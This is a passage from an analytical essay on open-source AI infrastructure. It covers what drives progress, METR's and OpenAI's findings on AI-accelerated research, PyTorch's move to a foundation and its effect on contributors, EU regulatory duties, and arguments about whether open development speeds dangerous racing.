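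Better data may explain much of the difference. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, but now they select, rewrite and generate text for the tasks they care about. Surge AI, which supplies such data, had annual revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025. The largest gains come from distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the performance of the model it learned from, BERT, with 3 per cent of the training computation. That comparison leaves out the computation used to train BERT, so some of the apparent gain from a better method comes from computing power. Distillation can't explain all the progress, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

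If data explains most AI progress, shared training code spreads only a small part of that progress. Two teams can run identical versions of PyTorch and TorchTitan and get very different models because one has spent a year cleaning its training text.

### OpenCog

The history of OpenCog shows that a shared platform alone does not produce the capability its builders want. Ben Goertzel and his colleagues launched OpenCog in 2008 as an open-source base for building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human thought. The project began with code from Goertzel's company, Novamente.

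OpenCog was meant to combine several kinds of AI around one store of knowledge, the AtomSpace, which represents facts and ideas as a network. One component drew uncertain logical conclusions from this network, another evolved small programs to find patterns, and a third selected the parts of the network to focus on. When one component got stuck, another was supposed to help. Goertzel called this cognitive synergy and expected general intelligence to emerge from it.

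People used the code, for example to control animals in virtual worlds and to analyse genetic data. It never produced general intelligence, and the large advances in language and reasoning came from neural networks unrelated to it. Around 2020, the project's leaders began to replace the original system with a new one, Hyperon, partly because the original was hard to use and scale up.

OpenCog may have fallen short of general intelligence because its idea was wrong, and logic, evolved programs and a shared memory aren't enough to produce it. But the project also had little money, few regular developers and a tiny fraction of the computing power that went into language models. Its search through networks of symbols suited GPUs much less well than matrix multiplication does, so it may have lost what Hooker calls the hardware lottery. If the software was hard to use, engineering may have held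 it back as well. These conditions all applied at once, so we can't tell from the outcome which of them mattered.

An experiment could have separated the effects of engineering, ideas and computing power by changing one and holding the others fixed, for instance by giving a system 10 and then 100 times as much computing power to see whether it improved steadily. Deep learning passed a test of this kind with modest hardware. Krizhevsky's 2012 image-recognition network needed only two gaming GPUs, which suggests that a good idea can be shown to work on a small budget. Other good ideas need larger models before they show results. Epoch AI's review notes that training models to reason, which later became very important, would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. A laboratory that tried it in 2019 might have concluded that the idea was bad.

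### Anthropic's doubled pace

Between August and October 2026, METR spent eleven weeks studying research at Anthropic, using internal data on computing, staffing and unreleased models and interviews with about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far on what limits progress at a leading laboratory, although Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

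METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. On an index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Training compute had kept growing, but no faster than before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but called that number very uncertain.

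*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the acceleration ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and is 1.4x when the data include other laboratories' models. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

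If AI help caused most of the speedup, Anthropic had been short of labour, and extra labour sped up progress without faster growth in training compute. That would be good evidence against the view that AI research needs labour and training compute in fixed proportions. But training is only one use of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists four resources that could hold AI research back: human labour, computing for experiments, computing to run AI researchers, and computing for training. METR's finding about training compute doesn't show how much growth in the other kinds of computing contributed.

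Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it contributed a lot. If AI makes researchers more productive, they can use more chips for experiments, so a company has a strong incentive to increase both together. He uses a formula that Ryan Greenblatt proposed in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45.

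AI would have to make labour 3.5 times as productive to double progress through labour alone. If research computing grows at the same rate as labour, each needs only to double. Doubling labour alone would have made progress 1.46 times as fast, so AI help would account for 46 per cent of the increase, not 80 per cent. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half and says this doesn't depend on the exact formula.

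Employees' own estimates of their productivity are much higher. Those who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* With a fixed supply of chips, a twelvefold increase in labour in the equal-weights function from earlier gives 3.5 times the output in the Cobb-Douglas case and 1.8 times at an elasticity of 0.5. The lower elasticity fits the measured doubling better, which would mean that chips were already limiting these employees' output. But the estimates came from informal Slack polls, and METR treated them as very weak evidence. Faster coding also doesn't necessarily increase research output by the same factor.

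METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data would significantly hold Anthropic back over the following 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study as it received more detailed information. The conclusion also applies to a company that can spend billions of dollars on chips, and a university group could run short of them much sooner.

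*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI takes over research tasks from people, but explicitly leaves out the conditions under which a shortage of computing power for training or experiments would stop the process. Its predictions of acceleration are therefore not evidence that computing power is plentiful.

### Which research tasks AI agents can do

Two weeks after METR published its figures, OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated how often agents finished a research task without human help. The rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents themselves may have improved less than these figures suggest, because researchers may also have learned which tasks to hand over.

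The differences between types of task are better evidence of what is scarce. The figures below are from Infobae and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some cover broad categories of work and others cover specific jobs, so they may overlap.

| Type of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
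| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for inference systems | 25% |

These results are the best current argument that engineering still limits AI progress. Agents do worst at writing inference code, the kind of code that vLLM and SGLang provide, and they fail at most infrastructure tasks. If a company with some of the world's best agents still needs people for this work, smaller organisations probably do too, and a shared engine saves them work they can't yet automate. METR's findings also support this view, since help with coding and running experiments seems to have made research at Anthropic considerably faster.

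However, faster coding can speed up research only so much. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, considered what happens if other work is a strict bottleneck. In one example discussed under Kwa's post, researchers spend half their time coding and half on everything else, and each piece of research needs both in fixed proportions. Even instant coding would then only double their output. If they write far more than twice as much code, either the bottleneck is not strict or much of the extra code adds little to the research.

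One reader's comment on the post supports the view that ideas are scarcer than engineering. The reader's team can now test product ideas much more cheaply but finds good ones about as often as before. OpenAI researchers who worked on the pre-training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every idea they considered central and said AI helped carry the ideas out. The speedrun also supports this view, because changes that made the same calculation run faster explained only a small part of its gains up to early 2026.

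This may be changing. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some pre-training researchers told OpenAI that they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, its coding agent. One said that his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a modification. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. Infobae reports that one interviewee had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long. Even if people supply the ideas, ideas aren't necessarily scarce. A laboratory might have hundreds of promising ones and be able to test only ten at full size.

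The main argument for computing power is that ideas have to be tested at scale. Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described how many improvements look good in small experiments but fail in large ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. MiniMax and Zhipu can use the same frameworks, kernels and published papers as everyone else, so a lack of shared code doesn't explain why they trail the leaders. But developers of open models have often caught up within months despite having far fewer chips, partly by learning from stronger models' outputs. Reproducing a discovery seems to need much less computing power than making it.

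OpenAI's survey of its researchers also put a rough price on computing power. To keep their agents, they would give up 30 per cent of it, compared with 40 per cent of their team's staff. If they value the two losses equally, then in a Cobb-Douglas function with exponents a for computing and b for labour,

0.7^a = 0.6^b, so a/b = ln 0.6 / ln 0.7 ≈ 1.4.

Computing gets a weight of about 0.59 when the exponents add up to 1, compared with 0.45 in Greenblatt's formula. People who queue for chips every day may overrate their importance. If the answers are accurate, though, shared code that makes every chip 10 per cent more productive is worth more to these researchers than shared code that does the same for every colleague.

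## Who controls shared AI code, and does control affect who contributes?

Each make of chip needs its own code to perform at its best, and the chip's manufacturer usually writes it. This work is worthwhile only if the framework's maintainers accept the code and keep it working in later releases. PyTorch's licence gives everyone access rights, meaning permission to use and change the code, but far fewer people have control rights, the power to decide what goes into the main version.

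### How a change gets into PyTorch

Suppose an engineer at a chip company has found a faster way to multiply matrices on the company's chips. She copies the PyTorch code from GitHub, edits it and submits a pull request, asking the maintainers to add her change to the main version. Automatic tests run the new code on many combinations of hardware and software. A maintainer responsible for that part of PyTorch then reads the code, perhaps asks for corrections, and approves or rejects it.

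PyTorch has a hierarchy of maintainers. Module maintainers look after individual parts, core maintainers oversee them and set the overall direction, and a lead core maintainer decides whatever the others can't settle. According to PyTorch's *Governance process been actualized*, a file in the code repository is the official list of maintainers because it defines their permissions. Some other projects concentrate power further. Lightning AI's *Lightning Governance* leaves releases to the maintainers but requires them to consult a "benevolent dictator for life" (BDFL) on controversial changes.

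Only Meta employees could complete the final step of adding a change to PyTorch, so a maintainer's approval was not always enough, according to *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025). This was because Meta runs its own products on the newest PyTorch code, and the public version on GitHub was technically a copy of one inside the company. Yue and Nagle found the same arrangement in July 2024, almost two years after Meta had handed PyTorch to a non-profit foundation.

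### Control of the name and the money

Under the Linux Foundation's *The PyTorch Foundation Charter* (2022), the PyTorch Foundation raises and spends money for the project, and a governing board of member companies manages the foundation. The board can amend the charter only with the approval of the Linux Foundation, the parent organisation, which also owns the PyTorch trademark. When Meta announced PyTorch's move to the foundation, it promised that maintainers and contributors would still decide on releases, features and technical direction.

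A board member can therefore vote on the budget but can't order a maintainer to accept a change. If the two sides fell out badly, the licence would allow the maintainers to take the code and continue elsewhere. They would need a new name and would lose the test machines that the foundation's members provide.

Before the move, companies could not buy a board seat to steer PyTorch, according to the project's governance page at the time. Companies can now buy a seat on the foundation's board, but it does not give them a say over individual changes to the code.

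### What a chip maker risks

Suppose a chip maker must spend $20 million on software before PyTorch runs well on its new chip. If PyTorch keeps supporting the chip, the company will earn an extra $30 million from sales. The software is useless without PyTorch.

Once the chip maker has spent the $20 million, the firm that controls PyTorch can threaten to drop support for the chip and demand half of the extra earnings. The chip maker would rather keep $15 million than nothing, so it would agree. But $15 million doesn't cover its costs, so a chip maker that foresees the demand won't invest. Economists call this danger hold-up. It prevents an investment that would have left the two companies $10 million better off in total.

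Hold-up can occur without blackmail if the controlling firm redesigns PyTorch to suit its own needs. If there is more than a one-in-three chance that this makes the chip maker's software useless before any sales come in, the chip maker's expected earnings fall below $20 million. A contract offers little protection because nobody can list every technical decision the maintainers will face over the next five years. The chip maker could keep its own fork, but its customers want a chip that works with the version everyone else uses.

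A company that only builds applications with PyTorch has less to fear from the controlling firm. It can keep using any correction it contributes, whatever the firm does next, and the commands it relies on rarely change much. Yue and Nagle therefore predicted that when a single firm gives up control, complementors such as chip makers will increase their contributions more than users will.

### PyTorch leaves Meta

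In September 2022, Meta moved PyTorch to the new PyTorch Foundation. AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia joined Meta as founding members, according to the Linux Foundation (2022). The code was already free and its licence stayed the same, so the move changed who controlled the code but not who could access it. The move also surprised most outsiders, so it offers a rare chance to study the effect of control.

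Yue and Nagle collected the public record of changes to PyTorch from April 2020 to September 2023 and found 4,138 contributors. They used email addresses and online profiles to work out who employed each person, then recorded whether the person had contributed in each of the 42 months. They treated April to September 2022 as a transition, because some companies had probably heard about the plan by then. Their regression results imply the following shares of people who contributed in an average month:

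| Group | People | Before | Transition | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1,402 | 12.1% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| Outside companies | 569 | 11.2% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| – of which chip makers | 265 | 9.9% | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| – of which application developers and cloud providers | 304 | 12.0% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| No known company | 2,167 | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

Yue and Nagle report that outside companies' participation rose by about 25 per cent, but they divided the increase by the rate after the move. Measured against the rate before it, the increase is 35 per cent. Chip makers account for all of the increase. Their participation doubled, while that of other companies fell slightly, by an amount too small to distinguish from chance.

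A simple comparison of before and after could mistake a general trend for an effect of the move. Yue and Nagle therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group of interest. For chip makers compared with other outside companies, the result in percentage points is

(20.15 − 9.93) − (10.66 − 11.95) = 11.51.

Another possible explanation is that excitement about AI affected chip makers more than other companies, since OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the move. If so, chip makers should also have contributed more to TensorFlow, which Google still controlled. But their participation in TensorFlow fell by 3.5 points, while other companies' fell by 5.3, a relative gain of only 1.8 points. After adjusting for this and excluding the 29 people who had worked on both frameworks, Yue and Nagle estimate the effect on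 chip makers' participation in PyTorch at 9.8 points.

### Did Meta withdraw?

The size of Meta's withdrawal is less clear. The study's abstract describes a small decrease in Meta's contributions, but its introduction describes a sharp drop. Both have some basis, because Meta's participation rose during the transition and then fell steeply, but only to about its earlier level. Relative to people with no known company, Meta's employees were 0.5 points less active after the move than before it, which is not a statistically significant difference. The difference becomes significant if the study period starts in May 2020 or later, because Meta's participation had been growing before the transition.

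Meta also announced about 21,000 job cuts between November 2022 and March 2023. Some of its PyTorch engineers may have stopped contributing because of those cuts rather than because the company had lost control. Yue and Nagle do not treat Meta's behaviour as an effect of the move, since Meta planned the move and may have intended to invest less anyway.

Multiplying the shares in the table by the number of people gives about 311 active contributors a month before the move, 399 during the transition and 354 afterwards. Yue and Nagle call the lasting gain very small and write in their discussion that there was no net increase in activity. The rise from 311 to 354 seems larger than they describe, but the earlier trend may explain part of it, because 311 is an average over two years in which Meta's participation was growing. Many of the extra people also belonged to no known company, and most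 such people contribute once and never return.

### How far to trust the result

The increase in chip makers' contributions came from companies that were not on the first board, such as Intel. Apple, which never joined the board during the study period, also contributed more. This suggests that Meta's loss of control, and not only the chance of a board seat, led chip makers to contribute more.

Yue and Nagle divided PyTorch into 158 parts and compared the six months before the transition with the six months after it. Where Meta reduced its work, outside companies tended to reduce theirs too. This is the opposite of what we would expect if chip makers had been filling gaps left by Meta's engineers.

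Nvidia is an exception, because its contributions fell. Until 2021, its GPUs were the only ones that PyTorch fully supported. Nvidia had little reason to fear that PyTorch would stop supporting its chips, and it may have lost influence when its competitors joined the board.

The study's main weakness is that it covers a single event that affected every PyTorch contributor at once, so no comparison group was completely unaffected. The overall rise among outside companies after the move is not statistically significant, although the rise among chip makers is. Some of the chip makers' work had probably begun before the move. For example, Apple released its software for running PyTorch on Mac GPUs in May 2022, a month into the transition, and is very unlikely to have written it in that time. The Linux Foundation also helps fund Nagle's research group, though it had no role in the analysis.

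Chip makers contributed more even though Meta's employees still merged their code. The chip makers may have cared less about who approved each change than about whether one company could decide to stop supporting their chips. The Linux Foundation told Yue and Nagle that companies did raise the question of support for different chips with the board.

### Why companies give software away

Osborne (2024), in *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, studied 43 donations of AI software to the Linux Foundation, using companies' technical pitches from before the donations, their blog posts from afterwards, a questionnaire and interviews with people involved. Companies wanted to attract outside contributors, reduce development costs and influence industry standards, and giving up sole control helped them do so. Individual developers inside the companies often pushed for the donations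 and organised them.

These are largely the companies' own explanations, and companies have reason to describe a recent donation favourably. The sample also includes only donated software, so it can't show how much better donated projects do than those that companies keep.

According to Osborne's review of earlier research, volunteers are often reluctant to work unpaid on a company's project and more willing to help a foundation's. But foundations don't always prevent a few companies from dominating. In OpenStack, a large collection of open-source cloud software, about 10 per cent of the companies made 80 per cent of the changes.

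### Who has the final say in open model projects?

Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects. They found five kinds of project: those run by one company, by one research institute or by several institutes, and grassroots communities sponsored by a non-profit or by a company. Someone usually kept the final say, even in the grassroots projects.

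EleutherAI, a non-profit, controls projects more tightly when more is at stake. Volunteers can start and lead their own projects, but staff make the final decisions about its training library and its test suite, lm-eval-harness. Dozens of organisations use the library in production and thousands use the test suite, so a careless change could break a lot of other people's work.

Even in BigScience, with its many working groups, Hugging Face's chief scientific officer held the final authority. An interviewee from EleutherAI thought that running BigScience by committee had taken too much work and time. They added that committees are inefficient at reaching consensus, and that decisions meant to guide dozens of people depend more on compromise than on agreement. This is only one person's view, but it indicates that sharing control takes extra work and time.

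Linåker and colleagues found that outsiders can contribute to software more easily than to a model in training, because they can change one part of a program without coordinating with everyone else. A Hugging Face developer told them that it would be nice to have one training framework that everyone contributed to, but that some teams want a full-featured tool for production while others want a light one for experiments. Joint governance can settle who decides between these needs, but a single program may still serve both groups badly.

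### The PyTorch Foundation in 2026

The PyTorch Foundation now hosts six projects from several organisations: PyTorch, vLLM, DeepSpeed, Helion, Safetensors and Ray. The company Anyscale contributed Ray, which distributes AI work across many computers, in October 2025, and the foundation announced nine new members the following February (PyTorch Foundation, 2026).

By then the foundation had 33 member organisations, according to a post by its outgoing executive director (PyTorch Foundation, 2026). A Technical Advisory Council coordinates the projects, and five working groups cover testing, security, support for different chips, use of several cloud providers, and related projects. Meta, Amazon, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia contribute engineers, hardware or expertise to the shared test system. A small project could hardly afford to test every change on so many kinds of chip.

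The top two levels of PyTorch Foundation membership cost $350,000 and $150,000 a year, and academic and non-profit institutions can join for free, according to the foundation. When the cloud company Nebius became a Platinum member in October, it received one seat on the governing board, and its representative also joined the Technical Advisory Council (PyTorch Foundation, 2026). Several of the same companies have influence over the parent organization, the Linux Foundation. Google, for instance, has a seat on its board through a Platinum membership there (Linux Foundation, 2026).

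These fees can't pay for much of the programming. Even if all 33 members had paid the highest fee, the foundation would have received $11.6 million a year. At $200,000 per engineer, that would employ 58 engineers and leave nothing for test machines or conferences. The member companies' own employees write most of the code, so a company can influence PyTorch by deciding what its engineers work on, even without a board seat.

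### Companies built around inference engines

Investors have recently paid for maintainers' time on a much larger scale. In January 2026, the creators of vLLM launched Inferact, a company valued at $800 million, with $150 million in funding. The same month, people behind SGLang launched RadixArk at a reported valuation of about $400 million. In February, the small company behind llama.cpp joined Hugging Face, which promised to leave technical decisions to the existing team.

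This money lets maintainers work full-time on software that used to depend on students and on engineers lent by other companies. It also gives them a reason to keep some improvements for paying customers. The foundation gives vLLM some protection, since Inferact can't take the name with it. But a company that employs most of the people who understand the code can still decide which features arrive first. A cloud company that builds its service on vLLM would then face a mild form of hold-up from a competitor.

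### Who reviews the code?

A widely used project may still be unable to pay its maintainers. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, received only about $2,000 a year in donations before a serious flaw in it became public in 2014. AI projects with rich corporate users are better funded, but the libraries they depend on may not be.

Coding agents make the shortage of reviewers worse. Suppose a project receives 200 proposed changes a month and a maintainer needs one hour to review each. The project then needs about 1.25 full-time reviewers. If agents make changes so easy to write that submissions rise to 800, it needs five. Better agents don't remove the problem, because someone still has to check good changes and decide whether to maintain them for years.

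Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In mid-2025, he estimated that about a fifth of the project's security reports were worthless AI-generated text, and that only about one in twenty described a real vulnerability. In January 2026, the project stopped paying rewards for reports, to remove the incentive to submit bad ones.

Agents can also help with reviews. Tan and colleagues describe projects that use them to sort incoming reports and make a first check of proposed changes. But they point out that the best agents usually require a subscription to a company's own tool, which records how developers pose problems, reject bad answers and correct mistakes. The company may then be able to use this record to improve a closed product, in which case volunteers who thought they were working for a shared project would also be producing the company's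 training data.

Simpson notes that PyTorch's contributors recently closed more than 3,000 reports in one month. Many concerned TorchScript, an older system for running models outside Python. Even a well-funded project can build up a backlog this large. The total doesn't measure how many problems were fixed, because maintainers also close reports about features they no longer support.

### Duties under European law

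European law treats the people who write shared code more leniently than the companies that sell products containing it. The EU's AI Act mainly regulates AI systems and models, and a framework such as PyTorch is neither. The act also requires a company that supplies components for a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, to agree in writing to give the system's maker the information it needs to comply. This requirement doesn't apply to developers who publish tools under a free and open-source licence. PyTorch's maintainers therefore don't need a contract with every company that uses PyTorch in a high-risk product, but the company remains responsible for the product.

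This exemption for tools does not cover general-purpose AI models. Developers of open models escape some documentation duties, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They lose that relief if the model is powerful enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk. The act's explanatory text also excludes from the exemptions any component that a developer charges for or otherwise makes money from, such as by selling technical support. This could matter to the new companies built around free inference engines.

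The Cyber Resilience Act deals with security flaws in software and connected devices. Most of its duties apply from December 2027, although manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since September 2026. The act distinguishes three kinds of participant:

| Participant | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Someone who contributes to free software that isn't their product | None |
| An open-source software steward: an organisation that gives lasting support to free software meant for commercial use | Have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report certain flaws and incidents |
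| A manufacturer that sells a product containing the software | Make the whole product secure, check the components, and provide security updates |

The PyTorch Foundation and its parent appear to qualify as stewards. Under the act, authorities can't fine stewards, but they can fine a manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a free component must tell the component's maintainers and share any correction it writes. This could bring shared projects useful corrections from companies that have never contributed.

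The act covers only part of AI because it applies to products. A company that sells a robot with an inference engine inside has to comply, but a company that runs the same engine on its own servers and sells only online access to a model mostly falls outside the act. The maintainers may receive many more questions from manufacturers that have to check their components, and the act doesn't require anyone to pay for the answers.

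### Company, foundation or public institution

The case for control by one company depends on how much that company contributes. Meta's employees have made 71 per cent of all changes to PyTorch. If they made 10 per cent fewer, everyone else would have to make about 25 per cent more to compensate. According to hold-up theory, control should go to the party whose investment adds the most value, and for a young project that is often the founder. A single owner can also decide quickly, as Facebook did when it accepted a slower framework in exchange for simplicity.

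A foundation becomes more attractive when many other firms have to invest too. Collier (2026), in *Stewardship, Not Ownership*, draws on more than a decade with OpenStack. He recalls that companies' versions of the code usually diverged slowly rather than through open conflict. Companies made useful extensions and never sent them upstream, or put off upgrades and kept private fixes because they feared that a new version would break something. He also warns that PyTorch could end up favouring one maker's chips without anyone intending it, if those chips get the best documentation and the most attention. Collier runs the PyTorch Foundation, so he has an interest in the argument, but Yue and Nagle's results for chip makers support part of it.

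Neither arrangement gives much say to people who can't pay for engineers or membership. Tan and colleagues want governments, national laboratories, universities and non-profits to host and maintain AI models and their infrastructure. They point out that companies can withdraw the cheap access that critics think the market already provides, as Alibaba did in April 2026 when it ended free access to its programming tool Qwen Code. They cite GPS and the internet as products of public institutions in response to critics who expect public projects to be slow and wasteful, and add that public money could also support existing non-profits.

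The argument about withdrawal is stronger for hosted models than for code. Nobody can take back a copy of PyTorch already on a university's computers, and if Meta lost interest, other companies could carry on from the last version. But a university can't easily replace the staff who correct faults and keep the code working on new chips.

Public funding could pay for that work without creating a government framework to rival PyTorch. France's public research institute Inria employed maintainers of scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, for more than a decade, and some later moved to a company that grew out of the institute. American national laboratories use EleutherAI's training library and have given the project some support. In both cases, public institutions helped maintain software that their own researchers needed, and companies could use it too.

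## Does faster shared development make AI safer or more dangerous?

Most people who maintain shared AI code assume that faster development is good. In his 2017 paper on openness, Bostrom largely agreed about the near future, because he expected economic benefits across many industries. He worried more about the period just before somebody builds AI that far exceeds human abilities. Its developers would need to make sure it did what they intended, which he called the control problem. He thought openness could make this harder, mainly by bringing competitors closer together. The extra speed concerned him less because he expected it to be modest.

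### Racing and the option to pause

If every developer has the same algorithms and source code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can work close to the frontier, with smaller gaps between them. Bostrom imagined a developer that has a fully working system but needs six more months to design and test its controls. A developer with a nine-month lead can do this work and still finish three months ahead. If its lead is only four months, a rival overtakes it two months before the controls are ready.

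A rival can also gain the lead by leaving out a safety measure that makes the AI slower or less capable. This risk increases with the number of rivals. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of going ahead without adequate safeguards, the chance that at least one does so is 19 per cent with two rivals and 65 per cent with ten.

This reasoning assumes that some safety work has to wait until the system is nearly finished. If developers can do that work earlier, they need only a small lead. The reasoning also assumes that the first developer to finish gains lasting influence, which a more careful developer couldn't undo by releasing a safer system later.

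Bostrom's argument would be much weaker if rivals agreed to slow down together. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, according to The Indian Express. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has reprinted a joint statement in which senior figures at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and elsewhere ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. The leading laboratories may therefore be willing to coordinate, but the request for government help also suggests that none wants to stop alone.

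The risk of openness also depends on timing. Bostrom pointed out that if dangerous AI is still far off, anything published today would have spread by the time the race gets close even without publication. A project could then be open at first and closed later. But a project that keeps the right to close can't credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, and that promise is one of the main reasons to want openness. It was also easier in 2017 to assume that dangerous AI was far off. The joint statement says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

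Bostrom thought sharing safety techniques, by contrast, was clearly good, provided it didn't reveal too much about how to build more capable systems. He also welcomed openness about a project's goals and governance, because developers who expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to cut corners.

Bostrom was less sure about openness on capabilities, which covers what a developer's systems can do and how fast they are improving. This openness helps governments and the public prepare, but it may also intensify the race between developers. A 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman shows how it could do so. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and s is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and each thinks the other's victory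 would be as bad as a disaster. If the leader is 0.3 ahead, it can choose a safety level of at most about 0.3, or the other team will win by choosing a lower one. The chance of disaster is then at least about 70 per cent. In the model, teams take fewer risks when they know less about one another.

### The case for open development

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued in his 2008 paper *Open Source AI* that an open design would discourage corruption, let many people search for errors and encourage political cooperation. He expected very intelligent machines to require changes to law and the economy, and the public can hardly help decide on those changes if it doesn't know how the machines work.

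In 2012, Ben Goertzel, who launched OpenCog, and Joel Pitt made nine suggestions for making open AI projects safer. They doubted that anyone could guarantee a friendly AI, but thought developers could improve the odds. One suggestion was to develop advanced AI sooner rather than later. They reasoned that AI built on the same ideas would advance more slowly on the computers of the time than on faster future ones, giving people more time to react. If they were right, shared code that speeds up development makes AI safer. The argument looks weaker now that companies spend billions of dollars a year on chips, because AI developed sooner could still advance quickly.

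Later defenders of openness have put more emphasis on who controls the technology. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and many others signed a statement organised by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. They accepted that open models carry risks, but argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer and that leaving control to a few companies is dangerous in itself.

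Bostrom's paper gives some of the best arguments that openness could make AI safer. A developer finds out quickly if its AI is less capable than it hoped, but can overestimate the AI's safety for much longer. Outsiders who don't share its optimism may therefore help more with safety than with performance. They may also be more willing to work on safety because everybody benefits from it, whereas the company's own staff have stronger private reasons to improve the product.

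He was much less impressed by the idea that many competing AIs would keep one another in check. Developers who use the same code and algorithms may build AIs with the same flaw in their controls, a more serious version of the common-mode failures that already affect shared software.

Free code also spreads power less widely than its defenders hope, because wealthy companies and governments can still buy far more computing power than anyone else. But Bostrom noted that if the last missing piece is an idea rather than more chips, openness gives a small group a better chance of supplying it.

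### Frameworks and released models

The best-known case against openness concerns models. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued that some AI models that match or outperform people on a wide range of mental tasks would soon be too dangerous to release, at least at first. Their concern was that these models could help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They thought the models of 2023 were arguably not yet that dangerous.

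Much of their argument concerns what happens after the release. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards or train it further to make it better at something harmful. The developer can't take the model back, and if it publishes a corrected version, a criminal who has found a useful flaw will keep the old one. British MPs heard similar evidence in 2026. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* lists the lack of safeguards for irreversible releases among ten weaknesses that a parliamentary committee wants the government to address.

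Seger and colleagues didn't extend this argument to all software. They wrote that openness has brought large net benefits for most programs, and that it helps defenders of traditional software more than attackers. With AI models, openness may help attackers more, because flaws take a lot of work to find and are often difficult to correct.

A framework such as PyTorch is much closer to traditional software than open weights are. It contains no knowledge of weapons and has no safeguards against misuse for anyone to remove. Anyone who wants to misuse it still has to find the data, chips and skill to train a capable model, whereas with open weights another organisation has already paid for the training. Nobody can recall old copies of PyTorch either, but nearly all users want bugs fixed.

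Inference engines fall in between. If a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, release-day support in vLLM or SGLang lets more people run it cheaply. But restricting the engine would burden all its legitimate users, and anyone with the weights could still write a slower program to run them. It makes more sense to address the risk when deciding whether to release the model.

The racing argument applies to frameworks, though weakly. Suppose a rival needs eight months to reach the leader's current level. A shared tool that doubles everyone's speed cuts this to four months, even though it helps everyone equally. The leader could then no longer pause for six months of safety work without being caught, unless the tool also sped up that work. Ordinary upgrades have a tiny effect, since making everyone 2 per cent faster shortens an eight-month lead by about five days.

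### Methods that improve frontier training

Publishing a new training method can narrow the gap much more. Suppose the leader has a secret method that halves the computation needed for a given performance, and the rest of the field improves its methods tenfold a year, which was Epoch AI's best guess. Rivals would need

ln 2 / ln 10 ≈ 0.30 years,

or about three and a half months, to make up the difference in other ways. If the field's methods improve only threefold a year, the secret is worth about seven and a half months. By publishing it, the leader would give up that much of its time for a pause.

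Major developers can adopt a published method quickly. Moonshot adopted Muon, the optimizer from the NanoGPT speedrun, within a year. Since no leading laboratory had kept Muon to itself, publishing it may not have reduced anyone's lead, but a laboratory that discovered something similar today would know that competitors could adopt it just as quickly once it was published.

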